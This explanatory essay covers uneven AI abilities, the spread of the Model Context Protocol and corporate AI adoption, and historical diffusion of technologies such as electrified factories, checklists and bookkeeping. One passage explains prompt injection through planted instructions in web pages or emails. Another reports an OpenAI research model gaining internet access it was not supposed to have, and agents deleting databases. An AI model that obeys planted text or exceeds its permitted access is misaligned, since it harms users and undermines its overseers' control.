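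Some lags persist for years. Dedehayir and Mäkinen compared computer games with the hardware available to run them from 1996 to 2006, and the games lagged throughout. They trailed processors by up to 2,300 megahertz, though that gap narrowed towards the end, and they fell steadily further behind graphics chips. Games companies may have had little reason to catch up, since a game that needs the newest chip has fewer potential buyers. A gap can therefore stay open for a decade, even in a fast-moving industry, if closing it isn't profitable.

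### Will the unevenness last?

*The Shape of Artificial Intelligence*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, describes a popular picture of AI's progress drawn by the writer Tomas Pueyo. A circle represents human ability. AI starts as a small, irregular blob inside the circle, then grows and sends out spikes until it covers the circle. The blob is still irregular at the end, but even its weakest points are beyond human level. According to Mollick, who disagrees with this view, the reasoning is that human ability is mostly fixed while AI's is growing fast, so AI's relative weaknesses won't matter once it is better than any person even in those areas.

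In this picture, AI is never level with people in all abilities at once, because by the time the last gap closes, it is far ahead in the others. Coey concludes that when abilities are this uneven, anyone who judges AI by its worst performance will recognise powerful AI late, even though that standard may seem cautious.

The data scientist Colin Fraser answered Pueyo by drawing AI as a star. The spikes grow longer with each generation, but the valleys between them stay inside the human circle. The two pictures differ in how fast AI's weakest abilities improve. An ability at a fifth of human level reaches human level in 2.3 years if it doubles every year, in 33 years if it improves by 5% a year, and never if it doesn't improve at all. Pueyo's outcome follows as long as every ability keeps improving, but it could take decades if one of them improves slowly.

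Toner gives four reasons to expect large differences in speed. The first is that some work is easier to check. Developers can train a model intensively when they can tell automatically whether it succeeded, as in mathematics and programming. It may take years to tell whether a business strategy worked, and even planning a child's summer camps around friends, reviews and dates has no obvious score.

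The second is context. A programmer can paste code straight into a model's context, but much of what people in an office know isn't written down. The third is how hostile the setting is. Scientists who use AI in their own research want it to work, but people will try to trick a system that is open to the public or used by the military. The last is how physical the work is, though Toner argues that the line between physical and non-physical work is blurred. A laboratory scientist can advise a colleague by video, but that advice draws on decades of handling equipment.

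Pueyo's supporters can accept all four reasons, because each could delay an ability without ruling it out. Toner agrees that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things. METR's data also partly support Pueyo's side, since AI systems did worse on messy tasks than on less messy ones but improved at a similar rate on both. The supporters' most ambitious reply is that AI will soon automate AI research and then repair its own weaknesses. Toner considers this a typical argument that the unevenness will disappear and allows that it may be right.

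But automated research would face the same checking problem. Both human and AI researchers need to know whether a change has helped, so automation would probably speed up work on the measurable gaps first. Pueyo's picture, in which the human circle stays the same size, is also harder to apply in hostile settings, because attackers can use better AI too, which keeps raising the standard a defending system has to meet.

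Toner's main reply is that the order in which AI gains abilities, and the time between them, matter even if it eventually masters them all. If two abilities arrive ten years apart, companies and governments have to deal for a decade with AI that has one and lacks the other. Progress so far on the abilities that researchers have measured repeatedly fits Pueyo's picture, though it is unclear how long the slowest will take. For memory in the model itself, nobody has yet measured enough progress to tell whether Pueyo's picture or Fraser's fits better.

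### When a gap can stay open

Complete automation has to wait until the last gap closes, but many of the benefits can come sooner. In Coey's model, an employer who can separate the steps of a job cheaply gives each step to the person or the AI, whichever does it better. Suppose a person is 95% reliable at each of the 20 steps, and the AI is again 99% reliable at 19 steps and 50% at the other.

| Who does the work | Jobs completed |
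|---|---|
| The person alone | 36% |
| The AI alone | 41% |
| The AI, with the person always doing the weak step | 78% |
| The AI, with the person doing the weak step half the time | 60% |
| One half of the job each, because the steps within each half are inseparable | 54% |

Together, the person and the AI complete about twice as many jobs as either does alone, even though the AI's weakness has not improved. If each step takes a person an hour and the AI works ten times faster, the job takes 2.9 hours instead of the 20 the person would need alone.

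The benefit shrinks in the last two rows. In one, the person doesn't always know when to take over, and in the other, the person has to do ten steps to cover a single weak step. Coey notes that an AI able to predict when a person would do better could itself decide when the person should take over, which would be valuable.

Experiments give only limited evidence on how well people divide work with AI in practice. The consultants at Boston Consulting Group couldn't tell when GPT-4 would mislead them, which suggests the table's 78% is optimistic. The Cochrane study, in which people reviewed every discrepancy, is more encouraging, but it had no comparison group that divided the work differently.

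Economists have mostly approached the question through theory. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) analyse how different paths of AI progress affect income from work. They describe a debate in which leading economists warn that removing AI's unevenness would make it a closer substitute for workers and could reduce the value of their skills. A gap that stays open could therefore benefit those workers.

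Employers can also redesign the work. Coey argues that today's jobs bundle tasks in ways that made sense before AI, and that there may be large incentives to split them into more separable parts. Employers might also create new sequences using only steps that AI does reliably, as automated materials laboratories already do. If an experiment no longer requires a machine shop, the AI doesn't need a chemist's skill in using one.

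Toner expects such changes to matter well before anyone builds a drop-in remote worker. Human-AI teams, or "centaurs", may remain useful for a long time, and organisations that can change their processes quickly may have the advantage, particularly new ones with few old procedures to replace.

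## How fast are organisations connecting AI to their work?

Employers can redesign work around AI's gaps only if the AI can access the systems where the work happens. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, the shared standard for connecting AI applications to other software, on 25 November 2024. Ten days later, someone published an unofficial connector for Google Calendar. But Anthropic didn't add a ready-made calendar tool to its Claude app until April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August, according to *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute.

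A programmer could therefore, within days, let an AI read a calendar, while ordinary users waited months. Even then, an employer had to allow the connection, and staff had to start arranging meetings differently. Writing a connector, granting access and changing how people work can happen at very different speeds.

### Writing the connectors

Anthropic's competitors adopted the protocol quickly. According to Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, OpenAI added support to its toolkit for building agents in March 2025 and to a developer mode in ChatGPT in September. In December, Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation it had started with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the foundation's supporters. At a conference described by the Agentic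 AI Foundation, the protocol's co-creator David Soria Parra argued that developers adopted it because writing the same integrations over and over was miserable.

Downloads of the protocol's development kits, the code packages programmers use to build with it, doubled every three to four months between December 2025 and July 2026. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025), reported over 97 million downloads a month in December 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million, and the project's own announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion.

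Most of these downloads probably don't represent a new user. OpenAI's agent toolkit downloads the protocol's code automatically, whether or not the programmer needs it. Some agents also start on a fresh virtual machine each time and may reinstall the same connector.

The number of connectors (the protocol calls them servers) depends on what one counts. As of February 2026, Stein had found 19,388 real connectors with clearly described tools among 73,338 candidates. In *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 148,919 projects related to the protocol. They removed empty and inactive projects, then any that had fewer than three stars from other users, fewer than three contributors and fewer than 50 saved changes. That left 33,319 projects (22%), many of which use the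 protocol but are not connectors themselves.

Many published connectors are of little use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 valid projects as low-value or abandoned. Anthropic's directory of connectors for Claude listed just over 950 in July 2026, about one for every 20 that Stein had verified.

Even an official connector may cover only a small part of the product behind it. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study of 116 official connectors by Mastouri and colleagues, in which 92% of the tools just passed requests to an existing programming interface. The connectors exposed a median of 19% of the operations that interface offered. Having fewer tools can help, as it did for the Vercel agent that performed better with two tools than with 15. But a company that installs a connector for its accounting software can't assume an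 agent will be able to do everything an accountant can.

Programmers have mostly written connectors for other programmers. In Stein's data, tools for computer and mathematical occupations receive 92% of downloads, although these occupations make up 1.8% of employment worldwide. Office and administrative jobs make up 4.8% of employment, but tools for them receive 1.1% of downloads.

These figures exaggerate the difference, because an office worker who switches on a ready-made connection in a chatbot doesn't download anything. IT tools accounted for 80% of uses recorded by the registry Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads. Stein also cites a survey that asked practitioners where they had deployed agents. Of the 69 who answered, 48% named technology, 44% finance and banking, and 42% corporate services.

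AI now helps write the connectors too. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new connectors in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Programming will therefore probably take up even less of the time spent on an integration.

The protocol changes more slowly. Two years after its launch, it still has no stable, standard way to move a file between an AI application and another system, so developers have to invent their own. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a draft solution that the maintainers hope to finish by the end of the year. They have decided to release new versions of the main specification every six months. Proposals must be final two and a half months before a release, so one that misses the deadline by a day won't be released for about eight and a half months.

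Developers also have to keep old connectors working. The July 2026 version of the protocol breaks some existing software, though the maintainers promised at least a year's notice before removing outdated features. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* found that only 27.9% of client programs had moved to a newer way of sending messages, even though the old one was officially obsolete.

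### Getting permission

The protocol's maintainers report that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, which means establishing who is making a request and what they may do. A programmer connecting an AI to their own calendar needs only their own consent, but a company has to decide which employees may use the connection, which records it may access and who is responsible for mistakes.

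Better software can speed up part of this. If 1,000 employees each had to sign in to ten connectors separately, that would take 10,000 sign-ins. An addition to the protocol, stable since 2026, lets an administrator replace those with ten approvals, one per connector, and employees get access through the groups they already belong to. Anthropic is also testing a way to connect Claude to systems inside a company's private network without opening them to the internet.

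But someone still has to make the decision that these features carry out. That decision is harder when an agent acts through an employee's account, because the records may not show whether the employee or the agent made a payment. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, August 2026) lists agent identity among the protocol's priorities. Until systems can reliably tell agents from people, a careful administrator has reason to grant agents fewer rights.

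Organisations that grant access often limit how many steps an agent can take alone. In the practitioner survey that Stein cites, 68% restricted their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person had to step in. Agents in the OSWorld 2.0 tests could take up to 500 steps on a long computer task. An agent that needs several hundred steps for an expense claim would stop dozens of times under a ten-step limit, even if it could finish without help.

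There are few figures on how long companies take to go from first asking for a connector to using it every day. The calendar example shows how long chatbot developers took to offer a connection to the public, not how long an employer took to approve it. Employers probably differ widely, since a small software company can decide in an afternoon while a hospital may need legal and security reviews.

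### The finance office

The work of Toner's colleague, who manages grant money at Georgetown University, shows why permission may not be enough. A developer could write a connector for each of the university's portals or let an agent operate them through the screen. A Google Calendar connector can serve millions of people, but one for a Georgetown portal might serve only a few offices, so few outside developers have a reason to build it.

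If the university builds the connectors and grants access, the agent can search the guidance documents, but an outdated rule may look just as authoritative as its replacement. Someone who knows the current rules has to go through the documents and remove or correct the outdated rules. This would also help new employees, but the university has managed without it because experienced staff know which documents to ignore.

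Exceptions are harder still, because knowing whom to ask isn't enough. Toner says the colleague also builds relationships with the people who approve exceptions, so that they will help her. An agent could send the same email and get a slower reply or none at all. The university could write down who may approve each kind of exception, but that would change how people share authority, and some of them might object.

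Suppose it takes two weeks to write the connectors, 12 to get permission, and 26 to correct the guidance and settle who approves what. If each stage has to wait for the one before, the agent is ready after 40 weeks. An AI that writes the connectors instantly would reduce this to 38. Doing all three stages at once would reduce it to 26, but the office might not want to rewrite its procedures for an agent it may never get permission to use.

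These numbers are invented. A more capable agent could shorten the last stage by noticing that two documents conflict, asking which is current and keeping a note of the answer. The 2026 memory experiments suggest such notes can help a great deal in a stable environment. But the agent would still need colleagues willing to answer.

### What the surveys count

Surveys show much slower growth than download counts do. The US Census Bureau found that the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. The bureau asked the same question both times, so different wording can't explain the rise. But a firm where one person drafts letters with a chatbot can count the same as one where AI agents handle every order.

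McKinsey, a consulting company, asks about a more advanced stage of AI use. In its August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. These firms are much larger than most in the Census survey, so the 40% and 22% figures are not directly comparable. In McKinsey's survey, the share that reported any effect on profit before interest and taxes was 37% in both years.

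| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools in public connectors | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 (February 2026) | 36 times |
| Monthly connector downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million (February 2026) | 175 times |
| Monthly development-kit downloads | 97 million (December 2025) | 400 to 500 million (July 2026) | 4 to 5 times |
| Large firms scaling agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | 1.5 times |
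| US firms using AI | 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) | 1.2 times |
| Firms reporting any effect on profit | 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) | None |

The table makes the contrast look larger than it is, because downloads started near zero and have no upper limit, while a share that starts at 18% can't grow more than about 5.6-fold. Estimating when the share will reach 50% is a fairer way to judge the Census figures. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in another 56 months, in early 2031. If it follows an S-shaped curve, which is common when a product spreads, it will get there in about 40 months, in late 2029. Rounding alone could move these dates by a year or so, and neither date is an estimate of when the firms' work will have changed.

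AI may still be useful to the other 63%, despite the flat profit figure. A department can save many hours without visibly affecting the whole company's earnings, and competition may force the company to pass the savings on to customers. Firms also tend to put in time and money before they see the benefits. If the finance office spent 300 hours correcting its guidance and then saved ten hours a week, it would need 30 weeks to recover the time. Firms that began scaling agents in the past year may not have recovered what they put in yet.

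Honeycomb, whose software helps engineers monitor their systems, says AI agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. This is the company's claim about its own product, and its customers are the kind of technical users who adopt agents first. But unlike download counts, the figure measures what agents do after someone has connected them.

### Why useful access is also a risk

An agent that can send money or delete files is more useful than an AI that can only answer questions, but its mistakes do more harm than a misleading answer. Stein notes that agents have deleted live databases by mistake. Outsiders can also cause harm by planting instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads. Toner thinks these attacks, called prompt injection, are already holding back the wide use of agents.

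The danger comes from combining what an agent reads with what it can do. An agent with five connectors that bring in text from outsiders and four that can take actions has 5 × 4 = 20 ways for outside text to influence an action. Adding one connector of each kind raises that to 6 × 5 = 30. A shared protocol greatly reduces the number of connectors developers have to write, but a security reviewer still has to think about the combinations.

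Agents are also gaining broader powers. In Stein's data, tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%. A tool that only transfers money has an obvious risk, and a company can block it or require approval. Simply allowing or blocking a browser doesn't help much, because many of its uses are harmless but a few could be disastrous.

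Asking a person to approve each risky action is safer but slow. If an agent does 50 jobs a day and each requires 20 approvals, someone has to answer 1,000 requests. At ten seconds each, that takes almost three hours, and a person who approves requests that quickly may stop reading them. Employers can require approval only for large payments or permanent deletions, but they have to decide in advance which actions need it.

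Specialist guidance could speed up those decisions, but little exists. Chidambaram and colleagues found that only 1.4% of the GitHub projects they classified deal mainly with the protocol's security or privacy, and almost all of those concern general tools. They advise organisations in regulated or sensitive fields to carry out their own reviews, so many will have to work through the same questions separately.

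### OpenAI's pause

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI restarted training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

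The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has resumed training its frontier models but now bars internet access during this training. During the pause, the company also had teams of agents test its defences, and it fixed the weaknesses they found.

Outside reviewers have not confirmed that all of OpenAI's safeguards now work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several further weaknesses in a review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published in October. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

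Eleven days is short compared with the months an integration can take. But OpenAI controls its own models and harnesses and employs specialists to secure them. A university that discovered a similar problem would probably have to wait for its suppliers to fix it. Meanwhile, its finance office would need someone who still knew how to use the portals.

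## How long did people take to build their own institutions and infrastructure?

People's abilities are uneven too. Someone who can recognise a friend's walk from across a street may be unable to multiply two four-digit numbers without paper. A university finance office makes up for human weaknesses. Nobody can remember every payment from every grant, so the office keeps accounts, follows written rules and has people check one another's work.

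Many human institutions compensate for weaknesses like these. Writing preserves facts that memory would lose or alter. Courts give a dispute to someone with no stake in it, because people are poor judges of their own quarrels. Scientific journals let other researchers look for mistakes that the first one missed. The history of such remedies could suggest a timescale for AI's tools, but the remedies took anywhere from a year to several centuries, depending on what one counts.

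### How a crew finds its position

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins describes how a US Navy crew tracked its ship's position near land. Every few minutes, sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and read out their compass directions. Another sailor logged the numbers, and another drew each one as a line on the chart. The ship was where the lines crossed. If three lines formed a large triangle instead of nearly meeting at a point, someone had made a mistake.

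Nobody on the team had to be good at trigonometry, because the instruments replaced calculation with things people do well, such as lining up a sight and drawing a straight line. Measuring the ship's progress over three minutes removed more of the arithmetic. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so a ship moving at one knot covers about 100 yards in three minutes. The navigator can therefore find the speed in knots by dropping two zeros from the distance in yards, so 1,500 yards gives 15 knots.

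The crew could also reorganise quickly. When the ship's gyrocompass failed, they had to correct each direction by hand. During that one entry into harbour, they settled into a new, unplanned way of sharing the arithmetic. But they already had training, charts and a common routine, which navigators had taken centuries to develop.

### Prices, rules and elections

Institutions can do similar work for people who never meet. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes markets, bureaucracies and elections as technologies for handling information. When frost ruins a coffee harvest, for example, the price rises and cafés buy less, even if their owners never hear about the frost. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute traces this view to Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and the study of organisations. Simon thought people build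 large institutions because no one can process enough information to manage a complex world alone.

These remedies also have gaps. A price may leave out the harm from carbon emissions. Before 2008, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. People have added more institutions to deal with such failures, including libel law for print, deposit insurance for banks and securities regulators for markets. Farrell and colleagues point out that all of these took sustained effort.

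How long that effort took depends on the starting date. New York's stockbrokers signed their first trading agreement in 1792, and Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934. That was 142 years after the agreement but only five years after the crash of 1929.

Farrell and colleagues draw a different lesson for AI from this history. They see large models as a new social technology, like print or markets, and reject the idea that these models are becoming intelligent agents.

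### Double-entry bookkeeping and the pilot's checklist

Medieval merchants needed to track goods, cash and debts in several towns at once. Double-entry bookkeeping helps by recording every transaction in two accounts. A merchant who pays 100 florins for wool adds 100 to the wool account and subtracts 100 from cash. If a clerk writes 100 in one place and 10 in the other, the books are out by 90 and he knows to look for a mistake. (If he forgets the purchase altogether, they still balance.)

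The oldest surviving ledger that historians generally accept as double-entry bookkeeping comes from a Florentine firm that traded in Provence in 1299 and 1300. Luca Pacioli published the first printed explanation of the method in Venice in 1494, nearly two centuries later. It is harder to date when the method became widely used, but many businesses still kept simpler books in the eighteenth century, so it took more than 400 years to become common.

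Training probably accounts for part of the delay, since clerks mostly learned from other clerks before there were printed manuals. Small traders who could see all their stock also had less to gain from better bookkeeping. Poor bookkeeping caused small losses that a merchant could blame on bad luck, so no single disaster forced businesses to change.

The aircraft checklist began with such a disaster. Harrison (2025), in *How Technology Can Evolve Without Overwhelming Our Brainpower*, recounts how Boeing entered a new four-engined bomber in a US Army competition in October 1935. It climbed 300 metres, stalled and crashed, killing the experienced test pilot and another crew member. The plane was mechanically sound, but the crew had forgotten to release a lock that kept the tail controls from moving while it was on the ground.

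The Army gave its pilots an index card that listed the steps for take-off, flight and landing. According to Harrison, pilots then flew the bomber 1.8 million miles without an accident, though nobody can tell how many accidents they would have had without the card. The Army's first squadrons received these bombers in 1937, so pilots were probably using the card regularly within about two years of the crash.

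The checklist could spread that quickly because the crash was public and had an identifiable cause. The card cost almost nothing and fitted the existing aircraft, and the pilots' employer could order them to use it. Other professions took much longer. The World Health Organization launched its surgical checklist in 2008, 73 years after the crash. Surgical mistakes usually harm one patient at a time and are harder to tell apart from the effects of illness, and no single authority can order all the world's surgeons to use a checklist.

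Harrison also describes work by Helena Miton and Joshua Jackson, who argue that such aids help technology become more complex. Checklists and simpler controls made flying safer, which encouraged investment in more advanced aircraft that can test other human limits.

### Why factories took four decades to electrify

Pilots could use a checklist in the aircraft they already had, but factories had to be rebuilt to get the full benefit of electricity. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains why. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if this meant carrying materials back and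 forth.

Factories probably began using electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison started selling electric power. At first, owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way.

In the 1890s, some factories adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 such motors. One department could now stop its machines while the others kept working, and a breakdown no longer stopped the whole factory.

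The last step was unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts entirely. A few manufacturers tried it before 1900, but group drive still had defenders in 1926.

Saving energy was a weak reason to switch to electric motors. Group drive typically reduced coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so it cut those costs by at most 0.75%. The larger benefit came from arranging machines in the order of the work. With no shafts overhead, factories could also use travelling cranes to move heavy parts. In 1901, an engineering professor summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These reports came from satisfied users, not controlled comparisons. Many owners had bought motors to save coal and discovered the other benefits later.

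David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Unit drive was most useful in a single-storey building with a continuous flow of materials, and few owners would demolish a sound multi-storey factory to get one. If factories last 40 years, their ages are evenly spread, and owners electrify only when they rebuild, then 2.5% of factories switch each year. Reaching half of them takes 20 years, even if the technology is perfect from the start. Some buildings last longer. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that drove its old shafts with electric motors until 1962.

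Factories also needed cheap power, which depended partly on law. Between 1899 and 1909, most factory motors ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves. States then largely took over the regulation of utilities from town governments. This made regional networks easier to finance, and the real price of electricity fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917.

The table combines Devine's productivity figures with horsepower data from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. Direct drive means an engine or water wheel turned the machines without an electric motor.

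| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity | Direct-drive capacity (million horsepower) | Output per hour of labour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 5.8 | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 9.4 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 14.0 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 13.8 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 9.3 | 322 | 75 |

Direct-drive capacity hardly changed between 1909 and 1919, which suggests that factories as a whole were adding motors to their old equipment more than replacing it. Direct-drive capacity then fell by about a third in the 1920s. Output per hour rose by only 12% in the decade when motors passed half of total capacity, then by 72% in the next decade.

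The motors' share somewhat overstates the change, because unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines. A group motor only has to meet the average demand of its machines, while a unit motor has to meet its own machine's maximum.

The productivity surge also had causes other than electricity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring, and fewer workers left their jobs. David and Wright attribute the surge to these changes combined with electrification, helped by high investment in new factories. They also find that capital productivity rose more in industries that electrified more, which is evidence that electricity contributed.

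### The productivity J-curve

The economic historian David (1990) compared this delay with the slow payoff from computers. He noted that Edison's lamp and first power stations were about as old in 1900 as the first memory chips and microprocessors were in 1990. David (1989) had written that people in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". But only 3% of homes had electric light by 1900, according to the newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

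Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that a major new technology requires firms to retrain staff, redesign procedures and develop new products. National accounts include the cost of this work but miss much of the value it creates, because nobody sells a redesigned procedure as a separate product.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop making units and reorganise the factory, so output falls to 90 units a year. Measured productivity drops by 10%, even though those ten workers are creating something valuable. In the third year, all 100 workers are back in production and make 125 units. Measured productivity is now 39% above its low point but only 25% above where it began. Part of that 25% is a return on the earlier reorganisation, which never appeared in the accounts as an investment. On a graph, measured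 productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

Official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are investing and overstate it when the benefits arrive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected for this effect for computer hardware and software in the United States, and estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed.

The electrification data fit this explanation only loosely. Output per unit of capital did fall and then recover, but it had already dropped from 100 to 70 by 1899, when motors provided 5% of capacity, so most of the fall must have had other causes. Output per hour never fell between the years in the table, though hidden investment could have slowed its growth.

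The J-curve is also hard to test early on. Weak productivity figures, like the flat share of firms reporting an effect on profit from AI, could mean that firms are making investments that don't appear in their accounts, or equally that the technology isn't worth much. Records of how much time and money firms spend on reorganising would help tell these explanations apart before any benefits arrive.

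### How long technologies take to reach a country

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that they adopted newer technologies faster.

The data often don't show when a technology first arrived, so the researchers infer the date from how its use grows:

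y = a + b × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of how much a country uses the technology in year t, τ is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag. The constant a reflects how intensively the country uses it, while b and c describe growth over time. Because of the last term, use grows quickly just after the technology arrives and then more slowly. If c is 1, the term adds about 10 percentage points to annual growth ten years after arrival and 2.5 points after 40 years. So if a technology was invented in 1900 and the term adds 2.5 points in 1960, the technology arrived in about 1920 and the lag is 20 years.

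Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this approach to 31 technologies and 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years. Their results for individual technologies vary widely:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Countries with usable estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 25 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 49 |
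| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 35 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 32 |

For each century later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was about two-thirds shorter. Part of this trend is unavoidable, because recent technologies haven't existed long enough to have long lags. The 4G data end in 2023, so no country could have a lag of more than 14 years. 4G also built on existing mobile networks, while a country adopting the telephone had to start from nothing. The lags also depend on which invention date is chosen. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a 1954 laboratory cell, long before panels were cheap enough for most uses. Only 57% of their estimates for individual countries and technologies were both plausible and precise enough to use.

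Still, other evidence points to faster spread. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that differences between countries in how much they used a typical technology shrank by about 4% a year, which halves them in 17 years. Countries converged three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on earlier ones.

A technology that arrives early isn't always widely used, so *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 technologies, estimates the lag and the intensity of use separately. Fink and colleagues do the same and find that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. They find no such gap for recent mobile networks, but the data for those networks count everyone within reach of a signal, including people who have no phone.

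### First use, spread and full effect

These histories contain several kinds of duration:

| From | To | Years | What the span measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison's first sale of power, 1882 | First factory motor, 1883 | 1 | First use |
| Boeing crash, 1935 | Checklists for bomber crews, about 1937 | 2 | First use |
| First factory motor, 1883 | Half of US factory drive, about 1919 | 36 | Spread within an industry |
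| First factory motor, 1883 | End of the productivity surge, 1929 | 46 | Full effect |
| Invention of electric power, 1882 | Arrival in the average country | 49 | Spread between countries |
| Boeing crash, 1935 | WHO surgical checklist, 2008 | 73 | Spread to another profession |
| Oldest double-entry ledger, about 1300 | First printed explanation, 1494 | 194 | Spread of knowledge |

People can start using a new system quickly because it takes only a few who understand a problem and have the means to try a solution. How quickly it then spreads depends on how many people need training, how long their old equipment lasts, and whether anyone can make them change. The full effect may not come until users have reorganised their work and the law, wages and suppliers have changed too.

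Comparing the first use of one technology with the spread of another is misleading. A programmer published a calendar connector ten days after Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, while electric motors took 36 years to reach half of factory drive. Comparing these figures makes the protocol look about 1,300 times faster than electricity. But the first factory motor came one year after Edison first sold power, so comparing first uses reduces the ratio to about 36.

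## Can the equivalent for AI be built faster?

Electric motors took 36 years to reach half of factory drive, but software, unlike motors, costs almost nothing to copy. Medieval clerks could pass on double-entry bookkeeping only by teaching one apprentice after another, while a developer can send an improved model or connector to every user the same day.

AI agents can also use infrastructure that already exists, such as the internet and an office's accounts and files, whereas factories could not switch to electric power until someone had built a generator and run wires. A shared standard lets one connector serve many applications. Tools for AI are mostly software, which AI can help write, so a shortage of programmers may no longer delay them.

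### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose safety checks catch many memory errors before a program runs. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in a good result.

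The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner first spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, then tried the method on three files. When he set the agents to work on all 1,448 files, they were interfering with one another within two minutes, setting aside, restoring and discarding changes in the files they shared. He had Claude ban the commands that caused this and divided 64 agents among four separate copies of the code.

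For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning. In one case, they caught code that had compiled without an error but would have freed the same memory twice. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents produced the translation in about two days, then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 compiler errors. Most of the remaining time went into making the program work and pass its tests.

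Sumner accepted the new code on 14 May, 11 days after the work began. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

The agents needed rules, separate duties and independent checks, as a ship's crew does, and Sumner could set these up within days. But he relied on tools that programmers already had. Version control records every change and lets people undo it. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks and works whatever language Bun is written in, so it could show where the translation behaved differently from the original. Few other workplaces can automatically check their work this thoroughly or undo mistakes this easily.

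Users got the new version later. Claude Code began using it on 17 June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his own installation. Prisma, an outside company, reproduced a memory leak in the old version and found that the new one didn't have it. The first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after Sumner accepted the code. By then, the team had fixed 19 bugs that the translation introduced and completed 11 rounds of security review.

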